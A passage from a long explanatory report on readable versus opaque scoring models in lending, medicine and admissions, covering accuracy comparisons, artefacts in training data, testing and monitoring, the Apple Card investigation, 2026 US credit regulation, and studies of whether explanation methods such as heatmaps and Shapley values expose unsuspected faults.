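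The 0.051 in the last row overstates how much performance is lost by using a readable model, because the logistic regression used 44 inputs and XGBoost used 652. When Blattner and colleagues gave the same 44 inputs to a small neural network, it scored only 0.802, so added complexity alone did not improve the score. One company in the study built a model from 20 inputs, with a method meant to make it easier to interpret. The results do not identify that company's model, but all six company models scored at least 0.844, so it was at most 0.027 below XGBoost and at least 0.024 above the logistic regression.

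The credit rows also compare opaque models with logistic regression, the least flexible kind of readable model. In the hospital readmission data, logistic regression scored 0.752, and an additive model closed almost the whole gap between logistic regression and boosting. Nobody has published the same comparison on Zhao and Cochran's data, so it is uncertain how much of their 0.018 gap an additive model would close. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) claims that its readable models are just as accurate after more than 80% of their inputs are removed. It uses explanations of opaque models to decide which inputs to keep, so explaining opaque models can help in building readable ones.

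Deep networks have no clear advantage on ordinary tables of data. Blattner and colleagues' larger network scored 0.860 with all 652 inputs, 0.011 below XGBoost. *TopBench* (2026) cites recent comparisons in which no family of models performs best on every table. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a leaderboard that rates models much as chess players are rated. With default settings, an explainable boosting machine, a popular type of additive model, had 1,191.5 points and the boosted-tree program LightGBM had 1,183.8. On the chess scale, a lead of eight points means winning about 51% of contests. A conventional neural network reached only 1,193.9, even after tuning and averaging several versions. Comparing models at their default settings may favour the additive model, though, since tuning raised another program on the list, PrismBoost, by 56 points.

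The strongest recent challenge comes from tabular foundation models, which train on billions of rows from many tables before they see a lender's data. The lender supplies its past cases and the new applicant's details, and the model predicts her outcome without further training. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) names TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 as the best on TabArena, a public ranking. Such a model has no curve for missed payments that a person could inspect, and its output depends on all the past cases supplied to it. Such rankings count wins, so they do not show how much AUC a lender would lose by choosing an additive model. *TopBench* notes that these models are limited on very large tables and tables with many inputs, both common in lending.

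### Essays, images and transaction histories

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as the columns of a loan file. A single pixel or word means little by itself, so a sum of curves over pixels would be neither accurate nor readable.

For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, the network might match its head and throat to those of a sparrow it has seen before, then add up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they were adapted from, though harder to train. But the network still computes the similarities in its opaque layers. A radiologist could notice that it had matched a metal token in the corner of one X-ray to a token in another, but would have more trouble noticing a pattern typical of one hospital's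 X-rays if it was spread across the whole image.

Essays are harder still for readable models. Such a model can count words or give each word a weight, as GRADE did with recommendation letters, but neither method can follow an argument. A university could have a language model rate each essay for clarity, evidence and originality, and then combine the ratings in a short, readable formula, but how the language model arrived at each rating would remain unreadable.

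The same problem is harder to see in long transaction histories. The categories in Zhao and Cochran's bank data, such as rent and salary, came from a data company's models. A scorecard built on those categories would be easy to read, yet a refused applicant might have lost points because the company's model had mistaken her salary for a refund. No result cited here shows how much more accurate a network using the raw transactions would be than such a scorecard.

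### Artefacts that remain in plain sight

Readable models learn artefacts just as opaque ones do. The 1990s logistic regression learned that asthma was protective, and the invented lender's logistic regression learned that its branch was safe. Caruana warns that jumps in a curve at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. In the pneumonia data, risk jumped at 67, possibly because people had retired and their access to health care had changed.

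Supporters reply that a visible fault is easier to find and repair, which is true if someone recognises it. Doctors knew that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients, but nothing about the invented branch would have alerted a credit analyst. An expert who redraws a curve also has to decide where to put the new one, and the data cannot show how many asthma patients would have died without intensive care.

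The number of terms also affects how readable a model is. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms, and they illustrated it by showing the six largest contributions for each of three patients. This explains individual predictions well, but no reviewer would study every graph, so an artefact in a minor term could go unnoticed for years.

### Readers who miss the mistakes

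People may also misjudge a model whose workings they can see. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 people to predict New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple formula with two inputs were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

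The participants were members of the public doing a short task, so the result is weak evidence about a specialist who spends weeks checking curves against the data. It is more relevant to loan officers and admissions staff, who have only a few minutes for each file. Seeing the full calculation may not help them catch errors, even if it helps the developer.

### Who gains from a little more accuracy

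A gain of 0.018 in AUC sounds trivial, but it can change the outcome for many people. In Zhao and Cochran's simulation with a 3% threshold, the switch to XGBoost raised approvals among groups that lenders often refuse, as well as among white applicants:

| Applicants | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious payment problems, but not recently** | 48.2% | 54.6% |
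| **Low to moderate income** | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| **Black or Hispanic** | 56.7% | 60.2% |
| **White** | 69.0% | 71.5% |

In all four groups, the lender also approved a smaller share of the people who went on to default. Zhao and Cochran estimate that the overall rise in approvals, nearly 4%, would equal about two million more credit card accounts at 2023 volumes. A readable reason may be a poor substitute for the loan when the scorecard refuses someone who would repay.

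The benefit depends on the lender. At a 7% threshold, more typical of lenders to risky borrowers, XGBoost approved slightly fewer people with older payment problems (77.5% against 78.3%). It still helped to avoid bad loans, because it approved a smaller share of that group's defaulters (36.4% against 45.3%).

Rudin replies that readability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can correct its data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. Reading the results and reprocessing the data led to much larger improvements. This evidence comes from one project, which she worked on, but the heart-rate codes in the pneumonia records show how a readable model can reveal a fault in the data.

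Zhao and Cochran report that lenders most commonly combine the two approaches, limiting a model's complexity and applying explanation methods afterwards. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes a continuing debate over how much accuracy and simplicity lenders give up with each approach.

Rudin proposes two possible rules for opaque models. The stricter would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performed equally well. The milder would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The milder rule fits the evidence on lending better, because the accuracy gap between opaque and interpretable models varies widely with the data and the models compared. It would also give lenders a reason to try interpretable models. Rudin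 concedes that a good interpretable model takes more expertise and computation to build, and companies that sell secret scores could lose their profits if a short public formula did as well.

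## The view that testing matters more than explaining

Some researchers think that hospitals, lenders and universities worry too much about how a model works and too little about whether it works. They would have developers test a scoring model like a new drug, measuring its results under realistic conditions and continuing to measure them after release. Most of the argument comes from medicine, where trials are routine.

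### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it helps. Patients accept both drugs because there is good evidence that they work. Doctors' judgement can be just as hard to inspect, since an experienced doctor may not know which details of a case led her to a diagnosis.

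London adds that a convincing theory can do harm if people trust it more than results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, and more of them developed the disease and died than in the comparison group.

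London thinks the model in the asthma case correctly predicted deaths under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. He would therefore restrict each model to the decisions it has been tested for. He worries that people are tempted to use readable models beyond those decisions, because they mistake a pattern they can see for a cause. A scorecard may show that owners of old cars default more often, but buying a newer car does not make a borrower less likely to default.

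### False confidence

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a related argument in 2021. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports that they accept explanations of a model's general behaviour but not of single cases. A doctor often cannot tell whether an explanation of one output makes sense, and relies on intuition instead. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes a similar objection from Babic and colleagues, who call the false impression of having understood a model "ersatz understanding".

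Ghassemi had studied how people use medical advice that they believe comes from a machine. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of her 2020 talk, experts rated such advice less reliable than advice from a person but were as likely as novices to follow it. Some doctors reached the right diagnosis only when the advice was right. A loan officer who says she distrusts the score may likewise be following it. As described, the study compared sources of advice, not advice with and without explanations, so it supports the worry about explanations only indirectly. Ghassemi also cited more direct evidence from the apartment-price experiment, in which people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

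She wants aggressive audits of medical models and thinks explanations can help auditors find flaws. But she believes doctors need a warning when the model is likely to be wrong, for example because it was trained on a different kind of patient.

Defenders of explanations reply that testing and explaining are compatible. Cinà and colleagues think thorough testing should be the default anyway, and that explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before they pay for a trial. They also point out that the problem with single cases is worst for images. A heatmap that highlights a kidney does not show whether the model recognised a kidney, but an entry in a health record or a missed payment in a loan file has a plain meaning.

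*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can make doctors more accurate even if it does not reproduce the model's reasoning. Testing could settle that claim. A lender could show explanations to a random half of its loan officers and see which half made better decisions.

### Testing on other people and changed files

The obvious first step is an external test, which bankers call an out-of-time test when it uses loans from a different period. Researchers often skip external tests, even in medicine. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a review of diagnostic models, finds that only a few of the studies it covers used data from other institutions.

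A developer who suspects a particular artefact can remove or swap it and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays. At the invented lender with a branch and a website, she could change only the place of application in a branch applicant's file. The predicted risk would rise from 4% to 10%. If the lender refused anyone above 5%, the same person would get the loan at the branch but not online.

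A swap test shows directly that the model relies on a feature, but not whether that reliance is justified. The developer might still believe that branch customers are safer. Deleting the feature and retraining the model is less conclusive, because proxies such as postcodes can take its place.

### Running the new model beside the old process

In a trial run, the new model scores every applicant but the old process still makes the decisions. The lender then compares the two. It will learn the outcome only for the people whom the old process accepted:

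| | Old process accepts | Old process refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **New model would accept** | Outcome known | Outcome unknown |
| **New model would refuse** | Outcome known | Outcome unknown |

The trial can therefore show that the new model would turn away people who repay, but not how many of the people refused by the old process would default if the new model accepted them. It would miss the branch model's mistake, because that model would accept all 300 of the branch applicants whom the loan officer refuses.

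The lender can fill the gap by lending to a few of those 300, chosen at random, as Monedo did on a larger scale. If it chooses 50, the model predicts two defaults, but about 15 should be expected, because 92 of the 300 would default. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. If each default costs $5,000, the test costs about $75,000, minus the interest from the 35 people who repay. This is good evidence for the sceptics' view, because the test exposes the fault even if nobody has thought about what the loan officer does. Shapley values would only have confirmed that the model favoured the branch.

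London also wants medical models tested in prospective trials that compare patients' results with those under usual care. A lender could run a similar trial by randomly assigning applicants to the old process or the new one. This would test the whole system, including how staff respond to the score. The lender would also have to decide which results to measure, because a trial that counted only defaults and profits could be a success for the lender and still provide no information about the people it wrongly refused.

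Universities have a harder time choosing a result to measure. Virginia Tech's arrangement resembles a permanent trial run, but it measures only how well the model agrees with human readers. Later grades would be a better standard, though the university has them only for students who enrolled.

### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, a lender can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but this is slow. If default means falling seriously behind within 12 months, a lender that makes 500 loans a month will have made another 6,000 before it has full results for the first 500. Missed first payments give an earlier but rougher signal.

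Some checks do not need outcomes. The lender can watch for changes in the share of applicants approved, the number of blank fields, or the relationships between inputs. In the invented collection where an artefact matched the label 95% of the time, the artefact and the genuine signal agreed in 770 of 1,000 cases. After the software change, they would agree in only about half. A check on the artefact column alone would miss this, because the artefact would appear as often as before, but a check on how often the two agree would reveal the change within days. The lender would still have to find out which of the two had gone wrong.

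Lenders can also compare approval and error rates across groups, such as men and women. An artefact often affects one group more than others, so an unexplained gap is a reason to look further. For most loans other than mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates can obscure a real difference or create a false one.

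### Faults that an average hides

Suppose a model is right about 90% of applicants, and an artefact that affects 2% of them cuts its accuracy for those people to 50%. The overall accuracy is then

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 50% = 89.2%

A fall of 0.8 percentage points in overall accuracy can mean a large rise in errors for a small group. Among 100,000 applicants, the model would now be wrong about 1,000 of the 2,000 people affected, compared with 200 before.

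A test might not reveal the fall, because with 2,000 test cases, chance alone can easily move the measured accuracy by 1.3 points in either direction. But if the developer looked separately at the 40 affected people in the test, she would find about 20 correct answers instead of the 36 she expected. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, even if she checked hundreds of groups.

She would find it hard to know which 40 people to look at. There may be no record of what they have in common, such as an old version of the application form or a transcript scanned at an angle. Tests that compare groups by age, sex and region would spread the 40 across every group and hide the fault again. Testing works best when a developer already suspects a fault or, as with the random loans, when the fault affects a whole class of people whom the lender can sample.

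The comparison with drugs also has limits. In a drug trial, researchers can follow the people who did not receive the drug, whereas a lender usually learns nothing about those it refused. A drug stays the same after approval, but lenders retrain their models and the economy changes. Cinà and colleagues add that medical trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and can quickly go out of date. They also question whether a drug is a better comparison than an X-ray machine, which only trained specialists may operate because its users have to understand how it can fail.

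### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got the card and how much they could borrow. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He also said that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he too had received much better terms than his wife. Within days the bank had reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

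The state's financial regulator investigated and published its findings in March 2021. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. In a simple form, such an analysis of credit limits estimates

limit = a + b(woman) + c₁(credit score) + c₂(income) + …

where b is the difference that remains between women and men whose recorded finances are the same. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of disparate impact. But the report does not give the estimates or list the inputs, so outsiders cannot judge how precise the result was.

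The choice of inputs affects what such a result means. A bank might give a $10,000 credit limit to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $4,000 to everyone else. If 60% of men and 40% of women have such a mortgage, the average limit is $7,600 for men and $6,400 for women. A regression that includes the mortgage shows no difference between the sexes, while one that leaves it out shows a gap of $1,200. Both results are correct, because the bank treats people with the same records alike but its rule gives women lower limits on average.

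The department found a similar pattern among the couples who had complained. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage or had a long credit history. The department accepted this as a lawful reason for different credit limits, although it acknowledged that credit records can reflect past discrimination.

At the department's request, the bank also explained its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator, citing factors such as debts, income and missed payments. The department found these decisions consistent with the bank's policy. It used the regression to examine how the bank treated women in general, and the explanations to examine individual complaints.

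The customers had received no such explanation. The department noted that the law required the bank to give reasons only when it denied credit, not when it approved a card with a low limit. The bank had also made customers wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit, a rule it dropped after the complaints. The department concluded that more openness could have reduced the confusion. It could use the regression to clear the bank of discrimination, but not to explain an individual limit, such as one that was low because a woman's name was missing from the mortgage.

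Many refused applicants also wanted something they could act on. In June 2020 the companies introduced a programme that gives some of them step-by-step instructions for getting the card. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had succeeded.

The same report describes a small success for testing. For some months Goldman Sachs let certain applicants with little or no credit history share their record of buying Apple devices, in case it helped to predict repayment. The bank ended the experiment when it concluded that the data did not make its decisions more accurate, which it could do without knowing how a model would have used the purchases.

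### What American bank supervisors expect

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that on 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced the guidance on managing models that banks had relied on since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes a sound check as examining whether a model's design and data make sense, comparing its outputs with actual results, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. Banks normally check a model before first using it, but the guidance allows exceptions when the business need is urgent.

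The guidance favours neither testing nor explaining. When a model's theory is hard to assess, reviewers may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. The guidance mentions out-of-time tests but not tests that remove or swap a suspected artefact. It also says that a supplier may withhold a model's code, data or method, and that the bank should check and monitor the model anyway. Tests on outputs are especially useful in such cases because they do not require access to the code.

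The guidance is not binding. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

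The new guidance excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that reads loan applications. In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners reviewing such systems. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers testing, monitoring and human approval of important decisions, but creates no new requirements for banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published questions that examiners may ask and documents they may request.

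### The dispute over unequal effects

Until 2026, Regulation B gave lenders a strong legal reason to compare their models' outcomes across groups and look for less discriminatory alternatives before anyone sued. A lender could be liable if a neutral rule had unequal effects on a protected group (disparate impact), even if nobody had intended them. The lender could defend the rule by showing a legitimate need for it, but could still lose if a less discriminatory alternative existed.

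In April 2026 the CFPB removed this liability from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Lenders must still give refused applicants reasons. The CFPB argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and that these words do not refer to effects. It also worried that the old rule might push lenders to balance decisions by race, which could be unconstitutional. National Law Review notes that lenders still may not use a neutral factor as a stand-in for race if they intend to favour or harm a group.

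An artefact would rarely meet that test, because nobody intends it. If a model learned to mark down a neighbourhood because of a quirk in old records, its residents would struggle to show that the lender had meant to harm them.

*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, summarises the CFPB's estimate of the effects. The CFPB expected lenders to save money on compliance and litigation, and some borrowers to benefit from lower prices. It also accepted that other borrowers might lose legal protection or find credit harder to get. It said it lacked the data to quantify the savings.

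On 27 May four organisations sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court had read similar words in employment law as covering effects, and that Congress had that decision in mind when it rewrote the lending law in 1976. Bills to limit the law to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. The complaint also objects that the public had only 32 days to comment on the proposal and that the CFPB's acting director had no lawful authority to issue the rule.

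Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell tests for discrimination in lending. They say they have lost work because lenders are cutting back on this testing. Both have a financial interest in the case, but if they are right, some lenders had been testing mainly for legal reasons.

Other laws still address discriminatory effects. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted claims based on unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Several states apply the same principle under their own laws. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact, including in lending, in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, though that law doesn't cover loans. Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts requires the company to test its underwriting models for discrimination every year, regardless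 of the federal rule.

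## Whether explanation methods reveal an artefact nobody suspected

People who use explanations to look for faults expect a careful reader to notice something odd about a faulty model, even if the reader doesn't know what to look for. Sceptics expect readers to find only the artefacts they already suspect, and to trust a faulty model more if its explanations look normal.

The successes described so far do not settle whether explanation methods can reveal an artefact nobody suspected. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained their classifier on wolves in snow, and anyone who knew where DeGrave and colleagues' X-rays came from would have suspected their network. Lapuschkin and colleagues did find the blue padding unexpectedly. But researchers who look at heatmaps and miss a fault do not know they have missed it, so these cases can be counted only in an experiment where somebody else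 knows what the model's faults are.

### Heatmaps of networks that know nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked the more basic question of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and made new heatmaps at each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmaps should look quite different. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images, so their heatmaps should look different too.

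The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM does a similar calculation in the network's last layer of image filters. But Guided BackProp, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same heatmap after the weights had been randomised. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. An analyst who saw a crisp outline of a bird might think the network had recognised the bird, even though the outline came from the photograph.

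Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value. If a picture shows a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the network has learned, and the heatmap traces the digit. After randomisation, these heatmaps still looked right, but their signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were soon unrelated to the original signs. Under certain conditions, one version of relevance propagation is equivalent to this product. The method used to find the horse tag may therefore share this weakness, so it is important that Lapuschkin and colleagues also checked their finding by editing the pictures.

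*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of the randomisation test depends on the pictures used. When each picture contains two objects and only one of them determines the label, Guided BackProp passes a modified version of the test. A method that fails the test may therefore still be useful for some tasks, and passing does not mean that a method will help anyone find an artefact.

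### Planting an artefact

Nobody knows for certain which features an ordinary model uses, so its explanations cannot be checked for correctness. Researchers solve this problem by planting an artefact. They add a hospital tag to every training image in one class, train a network, and then add the tag to new images from other classes. If the network assigns those images to the tagged class, it relies on the tag, and a good explanation should show this.

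In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They called a network faulty if adding the artefact moved more than 85% of other images into the affected class, and sound if the figure was below 10% for every artefact and class. The networks for hand X-rays sorted patients into five age groups, and the tag appeared on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

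The researchers then measured how similar different heatmaps looked. On their scale, 0.2–0.4 is a weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the averages for the tagged hand X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty network on a tagged image, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag** | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
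| **Faulty and sound networks, both on a tagged image** | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| **Faulty and sound networks, both on an untagged image** | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging, because all four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it. But the sound network's heatmaps, in the second row, looked moderately similar to these and often highlighted the tag even though the network ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore not be sure that anything was wrong.

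The third row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without it. The researchers conclude that the heatmaps would not alert her. Their figures support this less clearly, since three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which means the two networks' heatmaps did look different. But the engineer has no sound copy of her network to compare it with, so she would probably not notice the difference.

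The blurred background, which is much less conspicuous than a tag or stripes, defeated all four methods even when the researchers knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. One measures how strongly a network's output responds to a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", which the user defines by collecting example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal that the network was faulty. The other kind lists the training images that most influenced an answer. It listed tagged training images if the user started from a tagged image, which again requires the user to suspect the tag already.

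### What 200 people noticed

The same study asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible artefacts and told the others nothing. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, and the rest also saw one kind of explanation. The table gives the median answers.

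| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictions only** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Heatmaps** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Concept scores** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential training images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw explanations were less willing to recommend the faulty model than those who saw only predictions. Those who saw heatmaps or concept scores also preferred the sound model to the faulty one. But they still rated the faulty model about 3, the middle of the scale, and an undecided reviewer may well approve a model. Influential training images lowered confidence in both models equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores recommended against the faulty model.

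This supports the sceptics on the main point, although the study's title overstates how complete the result is. Explanations made people more doubtful without showing them what was wrong. They worked best for confirming a suspicion about something visible.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the people reading the explanations may be at fault. They also criticised the similarity scores. A high score means little by itself, because in a simulation heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the first of the three comparisons, where ideal heatmaps scored 1.

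In one study, researchers replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to tell faulty networks from sound ones. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on the remaining 60 networks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 72–83% of the time with heatmaps, 80–89% with influential training images and 71–74% with extracted concepts. With heatmaps of pictures from the affected class that did not contain the artefact, it was right 84–90% of the time.

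Explanations can therefore carry traces of a fault that people overlook. However, the classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same fault it had to detect, so it is more like the participants who were warned than those who were not. A fairer test would train it on stripes and squares and test it on a blur. If it succeeded, a bank could train such a detector on artefacts it had planted and use it to screen new models for other faults.

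### When two explanations disagree

An auditor's choice of explanation method can also change the result. On the invented scorecard, ranking by gradient puts card use first, because its weight is 1.0, compared with 0.7 for each missed payment. Multiplying each weight by the applicant's own figures puts missed payments first, with 1.4 for her two missed payments and 0.9 for her card use. Both rankings are correct, but the gradient measures how much the score changes per unit of each input, while the product measures how much each input contributes to her score.

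Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They applied six methods to models trained on tables, news articles and photographs, and compared the features each method ranked highest. Suppose one method's top three features are missed payments, card use and enquiries, in that order, and another's are card use, missed payments and account age. Two of the three features match, so their feature agreement is 67%, but neither is in the same position on both lists, so their rank agreement is zero.

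Explanation methods generally disagreed more on a German data set of 1,000 loan applicants, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS data about criminal defendants, which has seven, as more features leave more ways to disagree. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 10%. On photographs, LIME and a Shapley method ranked image patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods' rankings of single pixels had a correlation of about zero.

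Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, of whom 21 had run into such disagreements. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal differ on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusal. In a separate survey, 14 people who had met the problem said how they handled it. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, and five had no solution. These 12 people make up the study's much-quoted figure of 86% who rely on arbitrary rules or do not know what to do. The other two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful.

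*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. The auditor would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both miss the artefact. Correlated inputs are a deeper problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A loan file with several near-identical measures of a card limit is a typical case. A model may rely on one of these measures, and retraining from a different starting point may produce an equally accurate model that relies on another. If one of the measures is an artefact, it could rank first for one model and near the bottom for the other.

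### A limit on Shapley values

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods cannot reliably show whether a small change in a feature would change the output, which auditors often want to know. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the share it would have got alone. Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which follows the output as the input changes from a reference case to the real one.

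Two hypothetical models predict an applicant's risk of default from a single input, the share of her credit limit that she uses. Both predict a 10% risk for an applicant who uses 50% of her limit, and an average risk of 8% across all applicants, so the Shapley value of her card use is 2 percentage points in both. In the first model, risk is flat between 40% and 60% use. In the second, it climbs steadily from 6% to 14% over the same range. If she cut her use to 45%, her predicted risk would stay at 10% in the first model and fall to 8% in the second, but she cannot tell from the Shapley value which model she faces.

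Conversely, if the lender changed only the first model's predicted risks for people who use more than 80% of their limit, the average could rise to 10%. Her Shapley value would then be zero, although nothing had changed for her or for anyone like her.

The theorem expresses this as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the chance of saying that a feature matters near this applicant when it does, and specificity is the chance of saying that it doesn't matter when it doesn't. Flipping a coin gives 50% on both, and always answering "it matters" gives 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. The theorem shows that no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination of the two than these strategies.

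The guarantee holds only if the feature takes more than a few values and some of the comparison cases lie outside the range in question. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks usually meet this condition, but plain scorecards do not, and all the common methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly. The guarantee also concerns only the worst case, so Shapley values may still work well on most real models, though nobody can be sure in advance that they will.

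Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, including one of credit approvals, and used explanation methods to infer whether the output was sensitive to a feature and in which direction it moved. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

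The theorem leaves a direct approach open, which is to change the feature and run the model again. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five trials detect a single sensitive feature 92% of the time. For ten features that may matter only in combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers need about 20,000 trials.

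A lender could test each of the 652 inputs of Blattner and colleagues' larger network five times. That would take 3,260 runs per applicant, which is little work for a computer. The lender would then have a list of inputs that affect the score, most of them for good reasons, and somebody would still have to recognise the artefact among them.

### Grouping, concepts and follow-up tests

In reply to these results, supporters of explanation methods mainly argue that users can group many explanations instead of reading one, explain models in terms of human concepts, or treat an explanation as a lead and test it.

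Grouping cases or features avoids part of the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about a reader who sees the attribution for one case, whereas SpRAy found the blue padding by comparing heatmaps of many pictures. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, but that scoring groups of features can succeed. In the Bondora loan records, a single score for all 30 leaked columns would have been hard to miss. The Sum-of-Parts method learns its groups from data, so an auditor would not need to know beforehand which columns belong together.

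Automatic detection of artefacts has had some success with sequences, which resemble a borrower's transaction history. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that its method detected 79% of planted artefacts and raised no false alarms on unaltered data. The planted artefacts included one confined to a single point in the series, but an artefact spread over a year of bank transactions could be much harder to find.

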